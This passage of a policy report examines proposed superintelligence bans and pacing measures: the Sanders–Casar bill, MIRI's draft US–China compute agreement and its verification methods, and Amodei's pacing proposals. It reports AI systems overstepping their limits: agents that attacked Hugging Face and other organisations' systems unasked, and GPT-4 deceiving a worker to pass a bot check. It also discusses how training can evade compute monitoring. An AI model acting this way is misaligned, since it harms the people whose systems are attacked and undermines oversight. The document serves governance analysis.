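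- **A temporary pause.** Work on "advanced" AI would stop at once. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines this as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.
- **A Department of Artificial Intelligence.** It would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.
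- **Penalties.** Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to operate.
- **A foreign policy clause.** The United States would seek to prevent superintelligence everywhere through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls.

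The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a true approval requirement, unlike Anthropic's framework or the FRONTIER Act. But the pause has no fixed length. Congress could prolong it for years by not funding the department, and a president could end it quickly by appointing officials who wrote lax rules.

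The sponsors argue that the companies have already accepted the principle. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. It also cites the summer's incidents, in which models from all three companies broke into other organisations' systems. Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks "existential catastrophe" is the most likely outcome of the present course, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

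Some people who worry about superintelligence want something less drastic. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Casar acknowledges that others object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Trump could negotiate with China as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons. Trump told the United Nations that week that whoever won superintelligence would win, and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

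The bill has little chance of passing in its current form. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a new version would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and hopes some Republicans would support it.

### Whether the best models of 2026 already qualify

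Accounts of the bill differ on whether superintelligence must exceed human performance or only match it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published with the announcement, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of the same day referred to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. News reports on the bill introduced three weeks later also describe AI that exceeds humans, and Stan gives the range as "most domains or tasks". The sponsors therefore seem to have raised the threshold between the announcement and the introduction.

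The difference matters because AI that merely matches people is usually called AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could have used that remark as evidence that OpenAI had released an illegal product.

The number of domains and the human chosen for comparison matter as much. Suppose an official tests a model in ten areas of cognition. The model does better than a well-educated adult in six, equally well in two and worse in two. Compared with the leading expert in each area, it does better in one, equally well in two and worse in seven. Real models are similarly uneven.

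| Legal wording | Compared with a well-educated adult | Compared with leading experts |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range | 8 of 10: the ban applies | 3 of 10: open to argument |
| Exceeds humans in most areas | 6 of 10: the ban applies | 1 of 10: no ban |
| Exceeds humans in all areas | 6 of 10: no ban | 1 of 10: no ban |

The leading models of December 2026 do best in mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, where they sometimes outperform experts. Long-term memory was a weakness of the 2025 models, and someone who counted learning on the job, social judgement and practical planning as separate domains could find several in which people still do better. A "broad range" need not be a majority of domains, so today's best models probably meet the summary's definition if compared with an ordinary adult. They probably do not exceed experts in most domains.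 For readings between these two, the result depends on how one divides human thought into domains.

The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified" to reach the required level, so a company could not rely on a test that left out tools and reasoning time that users might add later.

A second definition covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives "undermining the U.S. government" as an example, which would take much less ability than disempowering everyone. Nobody can test the full ability directly, so evaluators would need an argument that a model lacks it, like the inability arguments in safety cases. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that the company's models of July 2026 did not meet this definition.

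### The list of precursors

Even a model that is not superintelligent could be illegal under the bill. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six it lists is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of them, and the ban on deployment covers use inside a company.

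Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its reading of it is plausible. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. By their account, frontier models already have two of the banned traits. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could argue about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

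The trait of deceiving humans could apply to even earlier systems. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 told a freelance worker that it had a visual impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A court might decide that Congress meant only persistent or strategic deception, but the word itself is not limited to those kinds.

If the ban does cover existing systems, the temporary pause would hardly matter for them, because companies would have to remove the trait or withdraw the model. Removing an ability completely is difficult, because the skills that let a model write good software also let it find flaws in software and improve the code used to train AI. A ban on possession could also affect a hospital or university running a downloaded copy of a capable model on its own computers.

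Reason adds that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A researcher who started a large training run knowing that the model might be able to automate AI research could be guilty without wanting that result. Supporters could reasonably reply that the law is meant to cover such cases, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. But American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, and the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is open to that objection.

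Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, so officials might leave ordinary uses alone. But if most of the industry were breaking the law, officials could choose whom to prosecute, which would revive the worry about political favouritism that followed the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June.

### Other places to draw the line

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, introduced a bill in 2025 with a narrower definition of superintelligence. Congress Docket summarises it as requiring both long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The bill would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level in the Sanders bill. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), its definition of deployment covers only access "outside the custody of the developer".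 A company could therefore use a model for its own research without legally deploying it, even though recursive self-improvement would begin with such internal use.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for the United States from a British campaign group, sets several thresholds for licensing. A developer would need a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud companies and data centres would need one if their capacity exceeded 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 250 chips at the speed per chip used earlier. A data centre at that threshold would take more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the requirement would cover many sites too small to train a frontier model quickly. That would make it harder to split a large run among small sites, but it would also mean regulating many businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

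ControlAI would also ban AI systems of any size that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment, or improve other AI systems. Improving other AI systems is easier to recognise than superintelligence, because inspectors could look at what a company's computers were doing instead of estimating a model's intelligence. Taken literally, however, this ban would stop companies from using a model to check training data or correct a line of code in a training program. A narrower rule could require a person to approve each stage when AI designs and runs experiments on new models, but companies would dispute how carefully that person had to review the work.

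| Line | When an authority could apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | After training, once someone has tested the model | The result depends on the domains and people chosen |
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less |
| Dangerous abilities | After training, or at checkpoints during it | Models may hide an ability, and many abilities have good uses |
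| Automated AI research | While the research is under way | Ordinary programming help is hard to separate from it |

*Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, records the common objection that no precise threshold separates advanced AGI from superintelligence, but legislators do not need one. They set speed limits and drinking ages at somewhat arbitrary points, and a safety rule can stop an activity well before it becomes dangerous. A mistake would do much more harm here, since a threshold set too low could ban valuable products and one set too high could fail the one time it was needed. Officials could use a compute threshold to choose which projects to examine and specific tests of ability to decide which to stop, which would be easier to enforce than the Sanders definition. Some campaigners would avoid the problem by halting development at the current level of capability, which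 would at least let officials compare new models with existing ones.

### The British bill and the Canadian campaign

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems in Britain. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British ban would directly affect at least one leading developer.

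Three days later, ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and peers that asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. ControlAI had spent the previous years briefing politicians individually. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its earlier, milder call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

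The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher propose a new law in a short speech but gives the bill little parliamentary time afterwards. Such bills rarely become law, and almost never against the government's wishes. Stan reports that the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November.

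Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is pressing for a different law. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers and for rules on the whole AI supply chain. Such a general bill is more likely to pass than a ban, and Parliament could later add a prohibition to it. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found in October that ministers had not agreed on how far regulation should go or which risks it should address.

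In Canada, a group of lawmakers is campaigning against superintelligence, also with ControlAI's help. They have not introduced a bill, so they have not had to settle on a legal definition. Canada has struggled to pass even general AI rules, and its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Most of the largest developers are elsewhere, so Canadian support would matter mainly in treaty negotiations.

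### What opinion polls show

Polls in both the United States and Britain have found majorities for strict rules, and usually smaller majorities for a ban.

| Poll | Sample | What the pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | About 1,100 American voters | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes, 16% no, the rest unsure |
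| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid developing AI smarter than humans? | 60% yes |
| The same poll | The same people | Should developers have to prove that AI is safe before release? | 87% yes |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Should the government keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or put speed first? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
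| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% never, or not until proven safe and controllable |

The British poll gives the clearest comparison, because the same people answered both questions. Support for requiring proof of safety was 27 percentage points higher than support for a ban. The American figure of 64% combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe, so it supports the Statement's conditional prohibition better than the permanent ban in the Sanders bill. Three of these polls come from organisations that campaign for stricter regulation and chose the questions, though this does not make the answers false.

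Wording had a smaller effect on support for the six-month pause proposed in 2023. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on how it described the proposal. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% against.

None of these questions included the possibility that a ban would remove a chatbot respondents already used, or that China would continue without a ban. All of them also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have increased support. People worry about AI for several reasons, and not all of these lead them to support a ban on superintelligence. In a September 2026 poll that Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A law that limited data centres' use of water and electricity might satisfy many of them, even if it didn't cover superintelligence.

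## A draft US–China agreement to halt development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that a ban in one country, such as the American and British bills propose, would achieve much. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American halt. If the United States and China both stopped, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets out a worldwide halt in 15 draft articles, with the United States and China in charge. A conference version from July 2026 presents the draft as one way to carry out the prohibition that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for.

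The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition, so enforcement does not depend on it. Instead, any unauthorised training above the agreed limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would measure computing rather than intelligence, which avoids the main difficulty with the Sanders bill but makes the choice of limits very important.

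### A council of two and its limits on training

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. Both countries would have to approve every decision, and either could veto proposals from the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit alone, but only for 30 days. Other countries could join the agreement without getting a vote. Scher and colleagues expect most to join anyway, because members could keep buying AI chips and non-members could not.

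| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors on the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, though the technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

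These limits are low. GPT-4 took about 21 times as much computing as the ban would allow, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²² FLOP would cost about $10,000. An American university would therefore need a Chinese inspector's signature for a fairly modest project. In the monitored band, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and stop the run if those copies looked worrying.

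MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need either, and MIRI concedes that the world would be "taking a gamble" that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to build one with the methods known when the agreement starts. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

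Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, used the same figure in a simpler treaty drafted two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The treaty would have banned companies and armed forces from developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. States would have regulated systems above 10²¹ FLOP and met at least once a year to review the cap. An international agency could have lifted the cap after finding "compelling evidence" that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti left the agency and most of the inspection system to later negotiations.

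### What 16 chips could do

Under MIRI's draft, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Smaller clusters could stay where they were. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would reach the limit by accident.

An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. If a developer gets half of that in practice, which is optimistic, 16 chips perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters and shows by when Scher and colleagues think authorities could find them.

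| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities should have found clusters above this size by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 8 months | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 3 weeks | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | Day 1 |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could easily pass the lower limit in secret, but would need four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP using 16-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues give two years for less precise 8-bit numbers, which developers increasingly use and which the chips process twice as fast. Four separate sites with 16 chips each could also reach the upper limit within a year on 16-bit numbers if they divided the work without losing time. That would be illegal, since chips that work together count as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were connected.

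### Why the draft also restricts research

Miotti's treaty lowers the cap as training methods improve. MIRI thinks this would fail within a few years. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. The next table shows how much computing a developer would have needed at the start of the agreement to match a run of 10²⁴ FLOP some years later. It uses that rate and a faster one, because MIRI believes the amount needed has recently been falling by well over threefold a year.

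| Years after the start | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

With threefold progress a year, a legal run would match GPT-4's training in the third year and be equivalent to about half of Grok-3's in the fifth. With sixfold progress, it would exceed Grok-3's within four years. The effect on small clusters is worse. The 16 chips that initially needed four years to match a 10²⁴ run would, after five years, need six days at the slower rate or four and a half hours at the faster one. To keep the original protection even at the slower rate, the authorities would have to lower the limit on unmonitored hardware from 16 chips to about a fifteenth of one chip, which an ordinary gaming computer would exceed.

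Algorithmic progress might slow once companies could no longer run large experiments, and some improvements help only in runs far above 10²⁴ FLOP. It could also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven on its own. In December 2025 MIRI suggested that the computing needed to match what another developer has already achieved might fall by as much as 60-fold a year, a trend known as "catch-up" progress.

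The draft would restrict four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train AI outside monitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. A division of the technical body would sort projects into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could carry out, fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

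Restricting research into better AI methods is censorship of science, and Scher and colleagues propose it reluctantly. They argue that AI improves through both more computing and better methods, so stopping only one would not stop progress. They point out that American law already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Whether the US constitution allows this is unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to publish an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, and the Supreme Court never ruled. Machine learning also matters to far more people than nuclear secrets do.

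The hardest cases would be techniques that make models both safer and more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it also made chatbots commercially useful. A strict official would have banned it, but the draft leaves such judgements to the technical body, which could allow similar advances if it were lenient.

### Finding the chips

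Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them. Inspectors could track new chips from the factories to declared data centres, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would need access to that too. Taiwan could accept the rules without signing the agreement, much as it accepts nuclear inspections.

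Chips already in use are harder to trace. Owners would have to report them, and governments would check the reports against sales records and look for sites that use unusual amounts of electricity. Ten thousand H100s draw seven megawatts before cooling, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres of that size. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than a home charger for an electric car, and MIRI admits that it "probably" could not reliably monitor clusters this small. The main text gives members 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but the implementation plan allows two years for the smallest clusters, which is more realistic.

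Smuggled chips are missing from many sales records. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips.

In research for MIRI, Robi Rahman simulated training spread across many small sites and found that a developer could pass 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the draft bans training, with less than $4 billion of hardware that no regulator would be tracking. A government could afford that. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its papers for a machine learning workshop, Rahman concludes that regulators would also need to track chips, limit unregistered hardware and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues likewise propose combining many imperfect methods to deal with hidden sites. A secret project on that scale would need suppliers, technicians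 and researchers, any of whom might talk. This is a good argument about a private company, but a weaker one about a state that can put the whole project inside a military base.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Members could keep running existing models (inference), so inspectors would need a way to distinguish this from training new ones. The most practical difference is how much data the machines exchange. During training, copies of a model on different machines must repeatedly share calculated changes to its weights. During inference, each copy handles its own users' requests and exchanges little data with the others. If the connections between machines were slow enough, a data centre could still serve customers but could not train a large model at a useful speed.

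Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two machines with two chips each. Training sent an average of two to three gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text requests sent about ten kilobytes. Making images produced the most traffic of any permitted use, peaking at 700 kilobytes. A limit of one megabyte a second therefore separated training from the permitted uses. Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, a method in which the machines train separately and compare results only once every 500 steps. It cut total traffic by about 99%, but the occasional exchanges still far exceeded the limit.

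The experiment supports the basic idea, but it used only four chips, far fewer than the 100,000 in a large data centre. The monitoring software also ran on the tested party's own machines, where that party could easily falsify its output. More seriously, reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference and produces comparatively little of the traffic that reveals training. Developers now get many of their gains from reinforcement learning, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin left open whether the limit would detect it.

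Other researchers are working on closer checks, and some have got further than others:

- Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a program that recognises training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading the data on the chip.
- Naci Cankaya showed that an auditor who knows the details of a company's setup can rerun a model's work and get exactly the same output, even on different hardware. A company could then declare what its chips had done, and the auditor could repeat a sample to check.
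- Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would record a coded fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a verification system that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. The equipment would go around the chips, so there would be no need to wait for new chips, and rival governments could inspect it more readily than they could trust each other's software. Ben Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could let states and companies prove they are keeping the rules without exposing their secrets.

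Controls built into the chips would take longer to develop. A chip could report its location, record its work or refuse to run without a current licence. Ansari (2026) rates 20 such mechanisms for feasibility in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that the ones policy proposals rely on remain "largely unexamined from an engineering perspective". Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could withstand attacks by a capable state that feared being caught. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

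An agreement signed tomorrow would thus depend heavily on people and cameras. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that governments might need about a year to put quicker technical measures in place. Negotiators could use that time if they started developing the equipment before settling the terms.

### Watching the researchers

Banned research leaves fewer traces than banned training. A person can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on hardware that nobody monitors. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on frontier AI, track where they went next, and place auditors in organisations whose work was close to the banned research.

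Scher and colleagues think monitoring researchers is manageable because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, of whom a few hundred may be essential. But some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Watching the 5,000 would probably slow a large project considerably. It would do much less to hinder a small group pursuing an unfamiliar approach. Scher and colleagues concede that such an approach might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

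In a later paper, Scher examined more than 20 ways of checking a research ban, including international search warrants and automated reviews of training code that would involve a person only when something looked suspicious. Nobody has tested such a system on a government trying to deceive it. Whistleblower protection needs no new technology, and MIRI regards it as the obvious place to start. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevented people from reporting violations, and offer informants and their families asylum abroad. An engineer working in a secret programme would have a strong reason to use these protections if they thought the programme might kill everyone.

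### Enforcement and withdrawal

A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection of any suspected site, and the country concerned would have to open it within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

A serious weakness is that the council can order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues borrowed the idea, only a large majority can stop an inspection. Each country would also run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned. That would help it find a suspicious building on the other's territory, but not get inside.

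Penalties would begin with sanctions and could include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Members could use them against any country that tried to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. A member that attacked would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell out these measures because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter. A nuclear power would find it much harder to carry out the threat against another nuclear power than against a small state.

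A country could leave on 12 months' notice, four times the notice required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to do this merely because a treaty required it. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's clusters.

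### Getting in and getting out

MIRI does not expect governments to sign the draft as it stands. It sketches a gradual route. The two countries would first promise not to start AI cyberattacks on each other's power grids, banks and hospitals, and begin tracking chips. They would then warn each other of large training runs and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. They would accept binding limits only after testing inspections together. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement argues that policies often lack support until a crisis or near miss changes people's minds. The early steps would be useful even if no crisis came, because each side would know more about the other's capabilities.

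The agreement has no end date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the halt, which Scher and colleagues think might have to last for decades. In the accompanying discussion, they suggest conditions for lifting it, including several years of demonstrated success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a single development project under international supervision. Both members of the council would have to agree to any amendment, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely.

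Critics who prefer a controlled slowdown see this as a basic flaw. They argue that alignment researchers learn by studying capable models and that more capable models could do much of the research themselves, so a halt might delay the discoveries needed to end it. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems may not solve alignment quickly, and that systems strong enough to do so might be too dangerous to trust with the work. They would rather prepare for a long halt that proves unnecessary than a short one that ends too soon. They also argue that people will be better placed to write the missing test after years of further research. That is reasonable, but a government deciding whether to join would want to know what it could eventually do to have the restrictions on its AI industry lifted.

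### New methods and existing models

A cap on training does not limit how long a finished model can reason. Since late 2024, developers have built models that reason at length before answering, which improves their results without further training. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warned that this shift could "derail" regulation based on training compute.

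The danger looks smaller in the data that Ruiloba Portilla collected during a fellowship at MIRI for *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026). On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP could match those trained with ten times as much, but they needed roughly 1.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 111,000 for the larger models. Extra thinking also helped less and less, and models with more training did better at any given length. Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about a second route, in which a model that thinks for a long time can produce high-quality examples for training its successor. The cost of doing this is falling sharply, but the public data do not show whether companies have turned it into a self-reinforcing cycle. Even so, according to the working paper on retrofitted data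 centres, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* would probably have to cover more than a model's total training compute or the share of chips used for training.

The larger problem is that the draft leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues explained in 2025 that these models did not "obviously" seem able to do much towards creating superintelligence. That judgement is harder to defend now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research. Copies of these models could keep looking for better training methods after the human researchers had stopped. Sixteen H100s are enough to run even a very large model, and under the draft nobody would monitor a site of that size.

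Scher and colleagues foresaw this and treated it as a reason to halt early. They wrote that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments must control its use as well as its training, with more intrusive inspections. Inspectors would have to distinguish an agent improving a training algorithm from one fixing a hospital's software, and do so without reading everyone's data. With the methods tested so far, they can mostly tell only whether a chip is training a model or answering requests. The draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Applied strictly to the models of December 2026, that rule could shut down many of the AI services the agreement is supposed to preserve.

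## Proposals to slow development without stopping it

MIRI's draft would halt frontier training almost everywhere. Many people inside the AI companies instead want what they call pacing, which means slowing the advance of capabilities so that safety research, security and regulation have time to catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies to wait before using a new model to build its successor. OpenAI's leaders want companies to agree on a ceiling for capabilities and raise it only when safeguards improve.

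### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. The letter had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

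In an open letter, frontier lab employees asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the option to exist because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

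Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each does better by going fast whatever its rivals do, so they all go fast. An agreement can change this only if each company can check that the others are keeping it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause its training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

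### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for a slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents carried out attacks that nobody had requested. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

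Amodei thought that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one might behave. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

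His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each frontier company would take in embedded evaluators, who could check whether it was keeping its promises about pace. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support for some of this, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
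- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, while keeping their export controls on chips.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the call within hours. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Parekh adds that Washington then called it a hoax.

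### A waiting period in law

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit is the most specific proposal. Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei does not object to companies using AI for small jobs such as writing code to filter training data, which they have long done. The waiting period is meant to separate such uses from recursive self-improvement that no human directs or understands.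 He thinks that AI is not yet capable of this but may be soon, and that no company should allow it.

The rest of the outline is stricter than the framework Anthropic published in June. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before its release, when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block its training as well as its release. In September Amodei considered limiting the computing power companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds, under which the agency would stop a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching progress in safety and security.

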